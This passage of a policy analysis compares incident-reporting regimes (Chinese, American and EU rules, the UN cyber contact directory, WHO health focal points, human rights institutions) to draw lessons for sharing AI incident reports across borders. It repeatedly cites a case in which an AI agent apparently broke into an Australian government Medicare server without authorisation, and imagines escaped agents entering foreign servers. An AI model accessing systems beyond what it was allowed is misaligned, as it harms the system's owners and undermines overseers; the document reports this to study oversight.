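China's clearest reporting duty falls on the operators of computer networks. Under rules that took effect in November 2025, an operator must report a serious cyber security incident to the provincial internet regulator within four hours. If it runs critical infrastructure, it must instead report to its supervising department and the police within one hour. These deadlines are much shorter than the American ones, but they mainly ensure that the Chinese government learns quickly of incidents affecting Chinese victims. The rules do not clearly require a Chinese developer to report that its AI agent has broken into a server in another country, and it is unconfirmed whether any other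 Chinese rule does.

Domestic laws therefore leave a gap where foreign governments most need information. The binding American rules mostly require reports only after severe harm, and the Chinese rules mostly depend on which network was damaged. The EU's rules come closer to filling the gap, although its strictest deadlines for developers of powerful models are in a voluntary code. When an agent quietly enters a foreign server and harms nobody, the incident can fall outside every American and Chinese reporting duty, even though other states could learn most from this kind of near miss.

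### Starting with volunteers

The best argument for starting with voluntary reports is that governments do not yet share terms for describing the same event. OpenAI reported a vulnerability, Services Australia recorded a low-impact incident, and Albanese called it unacceptable. If all of them had used an agreed category such as "unauthorised access by an AI agent", the e-mail might have reached the right people within hours. A small group can work out such categories in a few months of trial reports, without new legislation. Hoefer similarly argues for a shared factual record, because governments, companies and victims will deal with harm more easily if they agree on what happened.

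Governments that share reports voluntarily can also build trust by starting with incidents that cause little embarrassment. A government that has seen its partners keep minor reports confidential is more likely to share an important one. And a legal duty to report will rarely bring in near misses among ordinary users, because no regulator can check whether thousands of hospitals and banks have reported everything that almost went wrong.

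The argument against sharing reports is that companies and governments will report what suits them. The Australian papers show how ordinary the motives are. On 18 September, a member of Gallagher's staff worried that OpenAI might make the breach public, having read that the company aimed to disclose some incidents within six business days. McDonald planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing without "mutual agreement". He may only have wanted time to secure the system, but for some days the government had as much interest as the company in keeping the breach quiet.

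Selective reporting can also make a more careful developer look more dangerous. Two developers' agents might each break into 100 outside systems. One developer reviews all its old logs, finds 60 of the break-ins and reports them. The other checks a small sample, finds five and reports those. Anyone comparing the reports would conclude that the first developer is 12 times as dangerous, which would discourage it from searching as thoroughly. Making reports compulsory would not fix this, because every reporting duty that starts when a company discovers an incident has the same flaw.

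The register of incidents that scientists called for in October 2026 could help if it recorded how companies searched for incidents as well as what they found. Each entry could give the dates when the incident happened, when it was discovered and when the victim was told, and each company could state how many of its agents' runs it had reviewed. The Medicare entry would then show the gaps of 54 days and 29 days side by side. Readers could see that OpenAI had searched thoroughly but reported slowly, which a count of incidents alone would not show.

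Some critics think all such schemes waste time. Matthias Spielkamp, director of the Berlin civil rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, objected to the September call, arguing that a worldwide agreement takes years to negotiate while the companies carry on. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* ("Heads of state demand strict control of advanced AI"), he says the EU and the US government should instead enforce existing laws, including those against hacking, and threaten executives with prison or companies with fines in the billions.

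He is right that enforcement need not wait for a treaty. But Australian officials doubted that OpenAI had broken any of their laws, so existing law may be less useful than he hopes. Very heavy penalties for the incident itself would also give companies a strong reason not to search their logs. It would be safer to punish late reports severely and treat prompt ones leniently, as the American aviation system does with pilots. The White House may be moving in that direction. According to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, the task force has urged agencies to limit the liability of companies that report critical incidents, although this is unconfirmed.

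The two approaches can be combined. Governments can agree on categories and exchange reports voluntarily, which suits them because no court could easily force them to. Developers need a legal duty to report because only they hold the logs. Australia may be the first of the September signatories outside the EU to try this combination. It planned to introduce an AI safety bill by the end of 2026, though Information Age now expects one in 2027. OpenAI has customers in Australia, so it would have some reason to meet a deadline in Australian law. The bill would help other countries most if it covered break-ins that injure nobody, set a second deadline for warning foreign victims, and named the official who has to send the warning.

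## The United Nations directory of cyber security contacts

The United Nations' Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory lists officials whom other governments can contact about a serious cyber attack. More than 120 states have joined it since May 2024. There appears to be no such list for AI safety, but governments could in principle already use the directory to report some AI incidents. An AI agent that breaks into a foreign server, for example, causes a cyber incident whatever its developer intended. The UN also checks whether the contacts reply and has published some of the results.

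### What a contact may and need not do

A UN working group on cyber security adopted the directory's rules by consensus in 2023. Under the rules, published as an annex to the group's report, each state may name a technical contact, a diplomatic contact or both. Technical contacts exchange technical details and ask each other for help. They may come from the national computer emergency response team, the specialists who detect and stop attacks. Diplomatic contacts try to prevent misunderstandings and can take an incident to more senior officials.

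The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs manages the directory on a password-protected website. Participating governments get login details through their missions in New York, and the public can see only a general description. An entry can include the name of an office or person, a phone number, an email address and the languages the contact works in.

Suppose an attack shuts down the computers of Uruguay's main port, and the hostile traffic comes from rented servers in Latvia. If both states have joined the directory, Uruguay's technical contact looks up her Latvian counterpart and calls or e-mails him. Under the suggested procedure, she gives her name and agency, describes the incident in as much detail as she can, asks for information and says how urgent it is. She also proposes a channel for further messages and names the Uruguayan agency that will handle the case.

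The Latvian contact can answer at once, or say that he will look into it and estimate when he will reply. Latvia then decides what to do. Its technicians could take the servers offline and save the logs, but Latvia may also share nothing. Under the rules, acknowledging a message does not mean agreeing with it, and telling a state about an attack from its territory does not imply that the state is responsible. This makes it easier to write and to reply, because neither government has accused the other or admitted anything. If ministers in Montevideo begin to suspect the Latvian government itself, the diplomatic contacts can also talk.

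The two officials send these messages through their own channels rather than through the UN. They keep what they exchange confidential and share it with others only if both agree.

### How quickly states joined

A group of government experts first mentioned national contacts in 2013, and another proposed a directory in 2015, according to *Confidence-building measures*, a history of the UN negotiations (Dominioni, 2026). In 2022, states agreed to create one. Digital Watch's *UN OEWG Secretariat issues call for PoC nomination* reported that the disarmament office asked for nominations in January 2024 and encouraged governments to send them by 15 April.

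By the directory's launch on 9 May 2024, 92 states had named a contact, according to Digital Watch's *Global POC directory established by OEWG on ICT security*. The number rose to 116 by February 2025. The latest public count appears to be from October 2025, when *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), put it at more than 120. Growth had slowed sharply, with 92 states joining in the four months before the launch and only about 30 in the 17 months after it. Roughly 70 of the UN's 193 members had still not joined.

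There appears to be no public breakdown by region. The EU said in February 2025 that its members had fully engaged with the directory's requirements, while states including Malawi, Ethiopia, Vanuatu, Laos and Cuba stressed the need for training or technical help. The gaps are probably mostly outside Europe, but this is a guess based on speeches.

The directory grew much faster than the EU's list of AI contact points, although no state had a legal duty to join it. But this comparison overstates the UN's success, because joining the directory is easier. A state can join by sending in the details of an existing official, whereas an EU member has to choose a regulator and usually pass a law.

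Members of the directory also have very few obligations, which helped them agree on it. Dominioni writes that some states had concerns about adding real-time information sharing or a way to settle disputes. Proposals for mandatory message templates and for a council to decide who was behind an attack did not win wide support. The agreement is shallow in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's sense, so the number of members is weak evidence that any of them would help in a crisis.

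### Who answered in December 2024

The disarmament office checks the list every six months with a "ping" test, in which it e-mails all the contacts and asks them to confirm receipt within 48 hours. The first test took place on 10 June 2024 and the second on 10 December, when the directory held 281 contacts from 112 states. An official from the office gave the results of the second test at a UN session in February 2025, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025).

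| Result of the December 2024 check | Contacts | Share of the 281 |
|---|---|---|
| Answered within 48 hours | 179 | 64% |
| Answered later | 22 | 8% |
| Did not answer | 67 | 24% |
| Not accounted for in the published figures | 13 | 5% |

The results look better by state. Every contact answered in 46 states and some did in another 46, so 82% of the states were reachable through at least one person. Nobody answered in the remaining 20. On the yardstick, this puts 92 states at grade 2 and leaves 20 at grade 1. A state where one contact answers and another does not may still be hard to reach, because a diplomat who answers cannot necessarily help a foreign technician who needs a server log.

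The 20 states where no contact replied also seem to have named fewer people. If the figures by state include late replies, 80 contacts never confirmed. At least 46 of them belonged to states where only some contacts answered, which leaves at most 34 for the 20 silent states, or 1.7 each, compared with an average of 2.5 across the whole directory. This could be because these governments have very few cyber specialists or because they don't care much about the directory.

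Some contacts may have failed to reply for mundane reasons. The office apologised for choosing a date close to Christmas, although 10 December was a Tuesday two weeks before the holiday. It also asked governments to save its e-mail address so that its messages would not go to junk mail. That problem would be worse in a real incident, when the message comes from a foreign official the recipient has never heard of. The office sent a formal note to the New York missions of contacts that had not replied, asking them to update their details.

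### What the checks leave out

The Russian delegate said at the same session that Russia's technical contact had found ten inactive contacts and at least four others who could not reply to Russian notifications because they had too little authority at home. In some cases an old contact answered while the new one did not. An official without authority can pass the UN's check because confirming an e-mail requires no decision, so the problem appears only when somebody asks the official for something.

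The 48-hour limit is also generous, since an intruder could copy a hospital's records in that time. The published figures don't show how many contacts answered within an hour, or whether technical contacts were quicker than diplomats. The contacts had some warning, too. According to Digital Watch, states knew at their December session that a second check was planned for that month. The office has since said it will not announce exact dates.

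The office could check contacts better with little effort by sometimes telephoning at night or on a weekend and asking a question that requires knowledge of the government, such as who can order a hosting company to preserve its logs. It could publish the median reply time for each type of contact without naming any state.

The results of later checks do not appear to be public, and one good result is weak evidence that contacts will keep answering once the directory is no longer new.

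### The exercise of March 2025

The disarmament office, UNIDIR and the UN's telecommunications agency (the International Telecommunication Union) ran the first simulation exercise in March 2025. They planned four three-hour online sessions, two for the Americas, Europe and Africa and two for Asia and the Pacific. Each state could send up to two people, even if it had not yet named a contact. Participants received a fictional incident and had to find one another and exchange information about it.

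The exercise tested more than an e-mail check does, because participants had to decide what to ask and what they were allowed to disclose. But they knew the date in advance, and the organisers were there to help. The exercise was also only in English, which the office attributed to logistical and financial difficulties. A contact in Senegal or Laos who would struggle to explain an attack in English had good reason not to take part, although the organisers could have learnt a lot from his attempt.

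The organisers do not appear to have published how many states took part, how long the messages took or what went wrong. In July 2025 the working group's final report called for regular exercises and checks. The directory has since passed to a permanent UN body on cyber security, the Global Mechanism, which was due to start work in March 2026.

### The same faults in older lists

None of these problems is new. *Operationalizing a Directory of Points of Contact for Cyber Confidence-Building Measures* (Dominioni, 2023) draws on interviews with people who worked with ten older contact lists. These lists included the cyber lists of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) and the Organization of American States, one shared by Japan and the countries of ASEAN, and the round-the-clock network under the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime. Others covered weapons, such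 as cluster munitions.

The interviewees complained most often about outdated contact details. Their next most common complaint was about governments that lacked the means or the will to set up a contact, followed by contacts that did not respond. Some governments had no handover when an official left, or gave the role to somebody junior. In 2025, Russia made almost the same complaints about the UN list.

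The study gives no reply rates, so the UN's 64% can't be compared with the regional average. The UN list has one advantage, which is that its rules require a check every six months. Six of the ten older secretariats, the offices that managed the lists, were responsible for exercises or checks, but Dominioni describes only "a few" as running ping tests. On average, about two people at each secretariat looked after the list, usually alongside other work.

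The UN encourages states to name the same people in its global directory and in regional ones. PIR Center's *Can a Global Contact Network Help Mitigate Cyber Conflict?*, an analysis by a Russian research institute, traces this advice to early proposals for the global directory, including a Russian one. Naming the same people saves small governments work and lets contacts who already know each other from regional meetings use either list. The drawback is that a government with one overworked official will rely on that person for both.

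### No public case of use in a crisis

There appears to be no documented case of the directory helping two governments handle a real incident. The Russian notifications are the only public evidence of its use, and Russia did not say whether they concerned real attacks. They show that somebody outside the UN has tried the directory, but they do not raise it to grade 3.

Governments may still have used the list, but the UN office would not know because the messages bypass its website. Similarly, Dominioni found that the secretariats of the older lists often had no data on whether members used them. The UN could collect this data without breaching confidentiality by asking each state once a year how many messages it had sent and received, and how many had led to action.

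### Whether an unused list builds confidence

Supporters say the directory has value even if nobody needs it. In 2021 an earlier UN working group declared that naming national contacts was "a CBM in itself" (a confidence-building measure). Of the 41 states that answered Dominioni's survey in 2022 and 2023, 39 considered a global directory important. But states that answered a survey about contact lists were probably keener on a directory than those that didn't.

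Naming a contact can't build much confidence by itself, because it takes almost no effort and a government that hacks its neighbours can do it as easily as any other. Russia, which Western governments regularly accuse of cyber attacks, is among the directory's most active supporters and has written guidelines for technical contacts. Germany and France raised concerns about misuse of the list and the need for safeguards, according to Digital Watch. Japan, which supports the directory, suggested clarifying "the real benefits of participation" to attract more states.

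The better argument for the directory is that regular checks, meetings and exercises familiarize officials with one another before a crisis. Albania's delegate said that on the day "our screens go black, we should know who should we call". This is plausible, but it supports using the directory before a crisis, and it does not apply to the 20 states where nobody answered. A wrong number may even do harm if the caller mistakes silence for hostility.

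A state accused of an attack need not answer, but its silence would be more revealing if the list were more reliable. Suppose officials in the attacked country think there is a 30% chance that the other government ordered the attack, and that a guilty government would ignore their message 60% of the time. If 36% of innocent governments also failed to reply in time, as 36% of contacts did in December 2024, silence would raise the officials' suspicion only to 42%. If just 5% of innocent governments failed to reply, their suspicion would rise to 84%. But a guilty government can avoid raising suspicion this way by promising to look into the matter, which is one of the replies the UN procedure suggests. The directory is therefore much more useful against criminals, whom both governments may want to stop, than in a dispute over an attack by one of the governments.

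The shortage of staff is easier to address, at least in part. The rules provide for an online tutorial and training courses, and a standard message form would help an official who rarely handles foreign incidents. The disarmament office shared an example form in March 2025. Mauritius wanted an agreed template and clear thresholds for which incidents to report, while South Korea wanted the example used only as a reference and Thailand asked for flexibility in emergencies. States had not agreed on a form when Dominioni wrote his history in 2026. None of this helps a contact who lacks authority, which only his or her own government can grant.

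Bringing companies into the directory is also hard. The EU has suggested opening it to businesses and other outside experts, but China and the United States were cautious about proposals for private-sector contacts. Their absence may not matter much in an ordinary attack, because the Latvian contact can ask a local hosting company to switch off a server. If the intruder were an AI agent, the contact might also need help from the agent's developer, which isn't in the directory.

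## National focal points for disease outbreaks

The International Health Regulations (2005), or IHR, require each of 196 states to keep an office, called a National IHR Focal Point, that the World Health Organization (WHO) can reach at any hour. States must also report certain events to WHO within 24 hours of assessing them, and answer when WHO asks about a rumour. These rules are much stricter than those for the UN's cyber directory, where a state may ignore every message it receives. The IHR took effect in June 2007, so the focal points have a far longer record than any AI contact official.

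### How an outbreak becomes a notification

Under Article 4, each state designates an office rather than a named person, so that somebody still answers when an official is ill or changes jobs. The office sends urgent messages to WHO, collects information from the rest of its government and passes WHO's warnings back. Each state must confirm its contact details by 31 March every year, according to WHO's *National IHR Focal Points*. The offices can look up one another's details on a secure website and talk directly.

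Suppose twelve workers at a poultry plant fall ill with severe pneumonia, two of them die, and the local hospital can't find the cause. Officials in the capital first check whether the disease is one of four that a state must always report, even after a single case: smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS. If it isn't, or if they can't tell, they work through four questions in Annex 2 of the rules:

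1. Is the impact on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

Two yes answers are enough to require notification. Here the first answer is yes because people have died, and the second is yes because the cause is unknown, so the state must notify WHO before anyone knows whether the disease passes between people.

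Annex 1 of the International Health Regulations gives national authorities 48 hours to assess an urgent report, and Article 6 gives the state up to another 24 hours to notify WHO through the focal point. A state can therefore lawfully take three days to notify WHO after national authorities receive the report.

Article 9 lets WHO use other sources, such as news reports, instead of waiting for the state to notify it. Article 10 requires WHO to ask the state whether those reports are true. The state then has 24 hours to reply or at least acknowledge the request, and to supply whatever public health information it has. The 2005 rules contain no penalty for a state that is late. Article 11 gives some protection to a state that reports early, because WHO generally can't pass the information to other governments until, for example, it has declared an international emergency.

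### Almost every state named an office

By 2012, five years after the rules took effect, all but one of the states had named a focal point, according to *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations* (Hardiman, 2012). In 2017, WHO had round-the-clock contact details for 98% of the focal points. No AI arrangement with more than a handful of members comes close to this coverage.

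Complying with the legal duty was easy, because every country already had a health ministry and most governments gave the job to people who worked there. The duty alone probably doesn't explain why countries complied, since the EU's AI Act also imposes one and most member states were late in meeting it.

South Sudan's focal point shows that a country can designate an office without equipping it. *Integrated disease surveillance and response in humanitarian context* reports that the health ministry gave the role to its director general for international health, but the office lacked staff and had no official telephone line or e-mail address for the role. In 2019 the country still notified WHO of a yellow fever outbreak and of measles in 20 counties, though these shortages may well have slowed its reporting.

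### What the offices reported about themselves

The best evidence on how focal points work comes from a study that WHO commissioned shortly before the pandemic, *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences* (Packer, Halabi and colleagues, 2021). The researchers interviewed 25 focal points from all WHO regions for 60 minutes each, then turned the themes into a survey of 56 questions. They sent it to all 196 offices in October and November 2019, and 121 answered, 105 of them in full.

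| Subject | What the focal points answered |
|---|---|
| Permission | Over 35% needed other ministries or agencies to clear a notification |
| Legal authority | 41% said a lack of authority to notify affected how promptly they did so |
| Access | Nearly 10% could not reach the ministries and decision-makers they needed |
| Other ministries | 55% thought most or all relevant ministries knew how and when to contact them |
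| Staff and money | 31% named too few staff as a cause of delay, and 34% too little money |
| Availability | Over 10% had no system for answering WHO at all hours |
| Equipment | About 17% had inadequate information technology |

The share of offices that need clearance is probably higher than it looks, because another 15% had never reported an event and did not answer. Among the rest, around four in ten needed another ministry's permission.

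About 96% of the staff said they had the expertise to discuss an event with WHO, and 93% knew their duties well. They had more difficulty when they needed something from the rest of the government or worried about the consequences of reporting. More than half said concern about what WHO would do with the information contributed to delays, 40% feared for their country's image, and a third feared for its tourism or trade. They cited these worries more often than a shortage of staff, so a larger budget alone would not make the offices report faster.

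It is also unclear how many offices meet the 24-hour limit. In the survey, 69% said they usually notify WHO within 24 to 48 hours of deciding that an event is notifiable, a range that may include both offices that are on time and offices that are up to a day late. Another 28% said they need 48 to 72 hours, which exceeds the limit.

The researchers published no figures on the officials' rank, but WHO's reviewers have repeatedly treated low rank as a problem. After the West African Ebola outbreak, a committee recommended that the offices have staff with enough seniority and authority to reach senior officials in health and other ministries. In January 2021, the committee reviewing the COVID-19 response concluded that the offices' "limited authority and status often lead to delays in notification".

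*National focal points and implementation of the International Health Regulations* (Wilson, Halabi and colleagues, 2021) combines the survey with the interviews and describes how the delays happen. In many countries, ministries outside the health sector check whether a notification is accurate and what damage it might do, and many of the people who check don't know the rules. The focal point has no legal authority over them. Some offices also reported absences and high staff turnover, and half of the governments surveyed had no plan for training their staff.

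The study found no evidence that states intentionally break the rules, but this is weak reassurance, because officials are unlikely to admit doing so in a WHO-backed survey. Even so, 5% of respondents said they had at some point decided not to notify WHO of a possible emergency. One gave the reason as "maybe fear of its impact".

The 75 offices that didn't answer are a more serious problem for the study, since an office with no staff or a broken e-mail address would be among the least likely to respond. The figures on experience suggest this kind of bias. WHO puts turnover among the officials mainly responsible at about 20% a year. If departures were spread evenly, only about a third would have five years' service, but 59% of respondents did. The two groups are not quite the same, since any member of staff could fill in the survey, but the survey probably makes the offices look more experienced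 than they are.

The published results also don't show whether the offices that needed clearance were the slow ones. That comparison would be the best available test of whether authority matters, and the researchers presumably have the data for it.

### An office that answers but can't report

In the poultry plant example, suppose WHO finds a local newspaper article about the deaths and calls the focal point at three in the morning. The duty officer answers within a minute and confirms that she has received the request. She has met the deadline for acknowledging it and would also pass a communication check like the UN's.

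By breakfast she needs help from two ministries. The agriculture ministry tested the plant's birds last week, and the results would show whether this could be a new kind of influenza. Its officials won't release them without approval from their minister, who is travelling. She also has to show the draft notification to the trade ministry. An official there who has never heard of the IHR notices that poultry is the country's third-largest export and asks for better evidence, which the agriculture ministry has.

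If each ministry takes two days, WHO hears from the office on the fifth day, even though the office has replied to every message. The office is clearly at grade 2 on the yardstick, but it can't reach grade 3 without help from two ministries that have no reason to hurry. The legal duty to notify falls on the state as a whole, so the trade ministry can put the country in breach of the rules without knowing that they exist.

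Some clearance is reasonable. A false alarm about bird flu could cost thousands of farmers their income, so the trade official is right to want the facts checked. But the rules already let a state notify before it is certain and send corrections later. Governments could also agree in advance that a notification goes out after, say, twelve hours unless a minister personally stops it. Politicians would stay in charge, but another ministry could no longer block a notification by failing to reply. Wilson and colleagues suggest that WHO collect examples of laws and agreements between ministries that have worked, which would help offices trying to persuade their own governments.

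### The first days of COVID-19

The pandemic began a few weeks after the survey closed. The timeline that WHO published in 2020 gives dates but not hours.

| Date | What happened | Relevant limit |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | WHO's office in China finds a notice about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health commission. WHO's system for scanning open sources picks up a report of the same cluster. | China must notify within 24 hours of assessing a notifiable event |
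| 1 January 2020 | WHO asks the Chinese authorities for information | China must reply or acknowledge within 24 hours |
| 2 January | WHO's representative writes to the National Health Commission and repeats the request | — |
| 3 January | Chinese officials give WHO information on the cluster | — |
| 5 January | WHO sends details to all states and publishes its first bulletin | — |

WHO said in its first bulletin that its office in China "was informed" of the cases on 31 December, which many readers took to mean that China had reported them. In its later timeline, WHO clarified that its staff had found the notice themselves.

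China's substantive reply came between one and three days after the first request, depending on the time of day each was sent. Article 10 gave China 24 hours to acknowledge the request and provide the information it had. If Chinese officials sent nothing before 3 January, they missed that limit. The timeline doesn't record whether they sent an acknowledgement on 1 or 2 January, which would have met only part of the duty. The Wuhan notice was already public, so it's hard to see why providing the available information should have taken more than 24 hours.

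It is harder to judge whether China met its duty to notify without being asked. The Wuhan notice described 27 patients with a pneumonia of unknown cause, seven of them seriously ill. The answer to the first two questions in Annex 2 therefore appears to be yes, which would have required China to report the event. But the 24-hour deadline in Article 6 starts only once a state has assessed the event. If the national authorities first learned of the cluster on 30 or 31 December, the 48 hours for assessment and the 24 for notification would have run until 2 or 3 January. China could therefore have been close to the legal limit when people in other countries were already reading about the outbreak online.

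The earlier delay happened in Wuhan. Doctors there had alerted local health authorities by 27 December, four days before the notice. On 3 January, the day China replied to WHO, police reprimanded the Wuhan doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about the disease. Several Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by about 5 January, but the genome became public only on 11 January. Local officials, police or laboratories controlled the information in each case, so a focal point in Beijing that could be reached at all hours would not have shortened these delays.

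The case is therefore weaker evidence about China's focal point than people often assume. WHO learned of the outbreak from open sources instead of from the office whose job was to report it, but this doesn't show when the office found out, whether it had drafted a notification, or who had to approve the reply. The dates would have been the same if the office was badly run, if it was well run but waiting for permission, or if Wuhan had withheld information from it. Determining which of these happened would require the internal messages, which the Chinese government has not published.

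### The new national authorities

WHO's members amended the rules in June 2024, and WHO has treated the amended text as current since 19 September 2025. Each state must now have a National IHR Authority as well as a focal point. The Authority's task is to "coordinate the implementation" of the rules within the country.

The change responds to the 2021 review, in which the committee found that a focal point's mandate was too narrow to cover much of what the rules require, such as getting different ministries to prepare and assess risks together. A body that can convene the ministries of agriculture and trade before an outbreak could remove some of the obstacles in the poultry example.

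However, the wording leaves plenty of room for symbolic adoption. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), which reproduces the amendments, shows that states must name "one or two entities" for the two roles, so a government can comply by giving its existing focal point a second title. States must take measures to carry out the change but need to adjust their laws only "as appropriate". The text gives the Authority no power to demand another ministry's data and does not let the focal point notify WHO without clearance. States must at least give WHO contact details for both, and WHO must pass them on to all other states, so a foreign official who gets no help from the focal point can try the Authority.

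Two smaller changes, both replacing "may" with "should", deal more directly with cases like Wuhan's. A state that has too little information to answer the Annex 2 questions "should" now keep WHO informed and consult it. When a state declines WHO's help and the risk is great enough, WHO "should" now tell other states what it knows. Neither change creates a firm duty, but the first makes it harder for a government to justify silence by saying its doctors are still investigating.

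The United States and Italy rejected the amendments. American officials objected that the new standards interfere too much with national health policy, according to 9colonne's *WHO: USA and Italy refuse to sign amendments to International Health Regulations*. That objection hardly applies to one part of the package, the National IHR Authority, which each government chooses under its own law and which takes no orders from WHO. Both countries must still keep a focal point under the older text. The number of other states that rejected the amendments is unconfirmed.

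Some governments that supported the amendments to the International Health Regulations needed legislation first. In Germany, the Bundestag passed an act approving them, but the second chamber still had to agree, according to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Bundestag adopts amendment of the International Health Regulations*.

There appears to be no public evidence yet on whether the Authorities have made any difference. Repeating the 2019 survey would show whether the share of offices that need clearance has fallen from over 35%, and whether more of them now notify within a day. This would be much more useful than a count of the states that have named an Authority, which would be easy to produce but not very informative.

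### How far the lesson carries to AI

AI contact officials will almost certainly have the same problem getting permission. An official who wants to warn another country about an escaped AI agent may need approval from ministries that worry about trade secrets, diplomatic embarrassment or the value of a leading company. If over a third of the health offices need clearance despite a binding 24-hour rule, AI contact officials, who have no such rule, will probably need it more often.

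Facts about AI incidents are in most ways harder to get than facts about outbreaks. An outbreak produces patients, whom doctors, laboratories, relatives and journalists can all notice, so WHO could learn of the Wuhan cases without waiting for Beijing. An AI agent can enter a server without anyone outside the developer knowing. In the Medicare break-in, even the victim noticed nothing, and an international body scanning the news would have found nothing to ask about for almost three months.

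The focal points' difficulties also arise mostly inside one government. A president can order the agriculture ministry to release its test results, but she can give a private company the same order only if the law allows it, and if the company is foreign she may have to ask another government. A National AI Authority modelled on the new health bodies could bring ministries together and still lack the developer's logs. For AI, developers therefore need a duty to report before the coordinating body is set up, or at least at the same time.

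Two parts of the health rules still seem worth copying. One is the request for verification. If a Portuguese hospital found strange logins from servers rented by an American AI company, a rule like Article 10 would let Portugal's contact ask the American office whether an agent was responsible and expect at least a first answer within 24 hours. The American office could meet that deadline only if it had the power to question the company the same day. This power would be much narrower than a general right to inspect models, so governments might find it easier to agree on.

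The other is the short list of questions in Annex 2, which lets officials report an event without first proving that it is a catastrophe. For AI, the questions might be whether the harm is serious, whether the system behaved unexpectedly, whether the incident crossed a border and whether the same thing could soon happen elsewhere. If two yes answers were enough, the Medicare break-in would have qualified even though nobody was hurt, because the agent behaved unexpectedly and entered a foreign government's server. The break-in would not have met most of the thresholds in American law.

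Such a list might produce too many reports at first, because AI agents behave unexpectedly far more often than new diseases appear. Governments could raise the threshold after seeing a few months of reports. They would find it harder to address the worry health officials mentioned most, which is what the recipient will do with the information. WHO's confidentiality rule only partly eases that worry, and WHO doesn't compete with the states that report to it. But an AI contact official would often be reporting to a government whose companies would benefit from the information.

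## National human rights institutions: which formal powers made a difference

The survey of health focal points left open whether offices with more authority also report faster. Researchers have made that kind of comparison for national human rights institutions, the commissions and ombudsman's offices that governments set up to watch over human rights at home. Like AI safety institutes, these bodies spread quickly with international encouragement, and critics often accused governments of founding them for show. Human Rights Watch called its 2001 report on African commissions *Protectors or Pretenders?* But more than a hundred countries have these institutions, and many are decades old, so researchers can compare them statistically.

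### What the Paris Principles ask for

National human rights institutions share a set of standards, the Paris Principles, which the UN General Assembly endorsed in 1993. Under these standards, an institution should have a basis in the constitution or a statute, a broad mandate, members from different parts of society who serve fixed terms, and enough money of its own to be independent of the government. It should also be able to hear any person and obtain any document it needs. An institution "may be authorized" to hear individual complaints, such as one from a prisoner whom guards have beaten, but the Principles do not require this.

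The Principles do not bind governments, but their wording had a large effect. Linos and Pegram (2016), in *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements*, found that both democracies and authoritarian states closely followed the firm terms. Authoritarian states did less or nothing at all on tasks that the Principles described flexibly, as if the text had never mentioned those tasks. This is a bad sign for the Network of AI institutes, whose mission statement uses flexible language throughout.

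Linos and Pegram also looked at whether countries that joined the trend late founded weaker institutions, as would be expected if latecomers mostly wanted the name. In *Architects of Their Own Making* (2016), they report that institutions founded after the UN's endorsement had just as many safeguards as the older ones. This is only partial evidence against symbolic adoption, because a government can write a safeguard into law and then ignore it.

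### How the institutions grade one another

The Global Alliance of National Human Rights Institutions (GANHRI) grades its members against the Principles. A committee of four institutions, one from each world region, normally reviews each member every five years. An A means full compliance and gives an institution the right to speak at the UN Human Rights Council. A B means partial compliance. Until 2017, the alliance also used a C for institutions that did not comply. The *Chart of the Status of National Institutions* (2011), published under the alliance's former name, the International Coordinating Committee of National Institutions, includes this grade.

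By 2017, almost 120 countries had national human rights institutions. GANHRI's *Chart of the Status of National Institutions* (2024) lists 91 with an A, the top grade, as of November 2024. If the total has stayed near 120, about three in four have an A, so the grade does little to distinguish better institutions from weaker ones.

Losing the A is more informative. The committee's reviews led to downgrades in Sri Lanka (2007), Honduras (2010), Thailand (2014) and Venezuela (2015). Rich democracies don't automatically get a high grade. The committee recommended a B for Belgium's new federal institute in spring 2023 (GANHRI, *Report and Recommendations of the Session of the Sub-Committee on Accreditation (SCA)*, 2023). According to GANHRI, an institution can challenge a recommendation before it becomes final, as Myanmar's did that autumn.

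The committee can also postpone a decision, which warns the government and gives it time to act. In 2016 it criticised how Australia chose its human rights commissioners but let the Australian commission keep its A rating. In 2022 it postponed its next decision on the rating. According to the Asia Pacific Forum, a regional network of the institutions, a newly elected government then introduced a bill to amend the commission's mandate and drew up new guidance on appointments. It says the commission kept its A rating in October 2023. This looks like grade 5 on the yardstick, since a government changed its law after a review by foreign peers, but the new government may have wanted the reform anyway.

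Postponement has been less effective in India. ThePrint's *UN-linked body defers NHRC accreditation for 2nd yr in a row* reports that the committee deferred its decision on the Indian commission two years in a row. The committee had also deferred a decision on it once several years earlier.

Critics also think some of the A grades are too generous. The human rights group Alkarama objected in 2016 that Qatar's committee kept its A despite a lack of independence from the government. Egypt's council announced in November 2025 that it had kept its A and called the decision a sign of confidence in its independence, according to Ahram Online's *Egypt's National Council for Human Rights retains top UN accreditation status* (2025). Institutions can also get help applying. The Asia Pacific Forum commented on drafts from Pakistan's commission and prepared its leaders for the interview, and the commission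 reached an A in 2024. Such coaching may improve the institution itself or mostly its paperwork.

### Abuse seemed to rise before it fell

Cole and Ramirez (2013), in *Conditional Decoupling: Assessing the Impact of National Human Rights Institutions*, asked whether a country's human rights record changes after it founds such an institution. They followed more than 120 countries from 1981 to 2004, measuring physical integrity (freedom from torture, unlawful killing and arbitrary imprisonment) and civil and political rights, such as voting and free speech.

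Physical integrity improved in the long term with all types of institution, but civil and political rights did not. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Education's account of the study, the rated level of abuse unexpectedly rose at first and did not fall until about five years after an institution was founded.

Ramirez told Stanford that the early rise came from better reporting. He compared it to a new sexual harassment policy, after which complaints go up because people feel able to make them. The article says only that closer scrutiny "may" explain the rise, or that people may have begun to count more kinds of treatment as abuse. Both explanations are plausible, but a real increase in abuse would look the same in the ratings. For example, a government might found a commission to deflect criticism just as it starts a crackdown.

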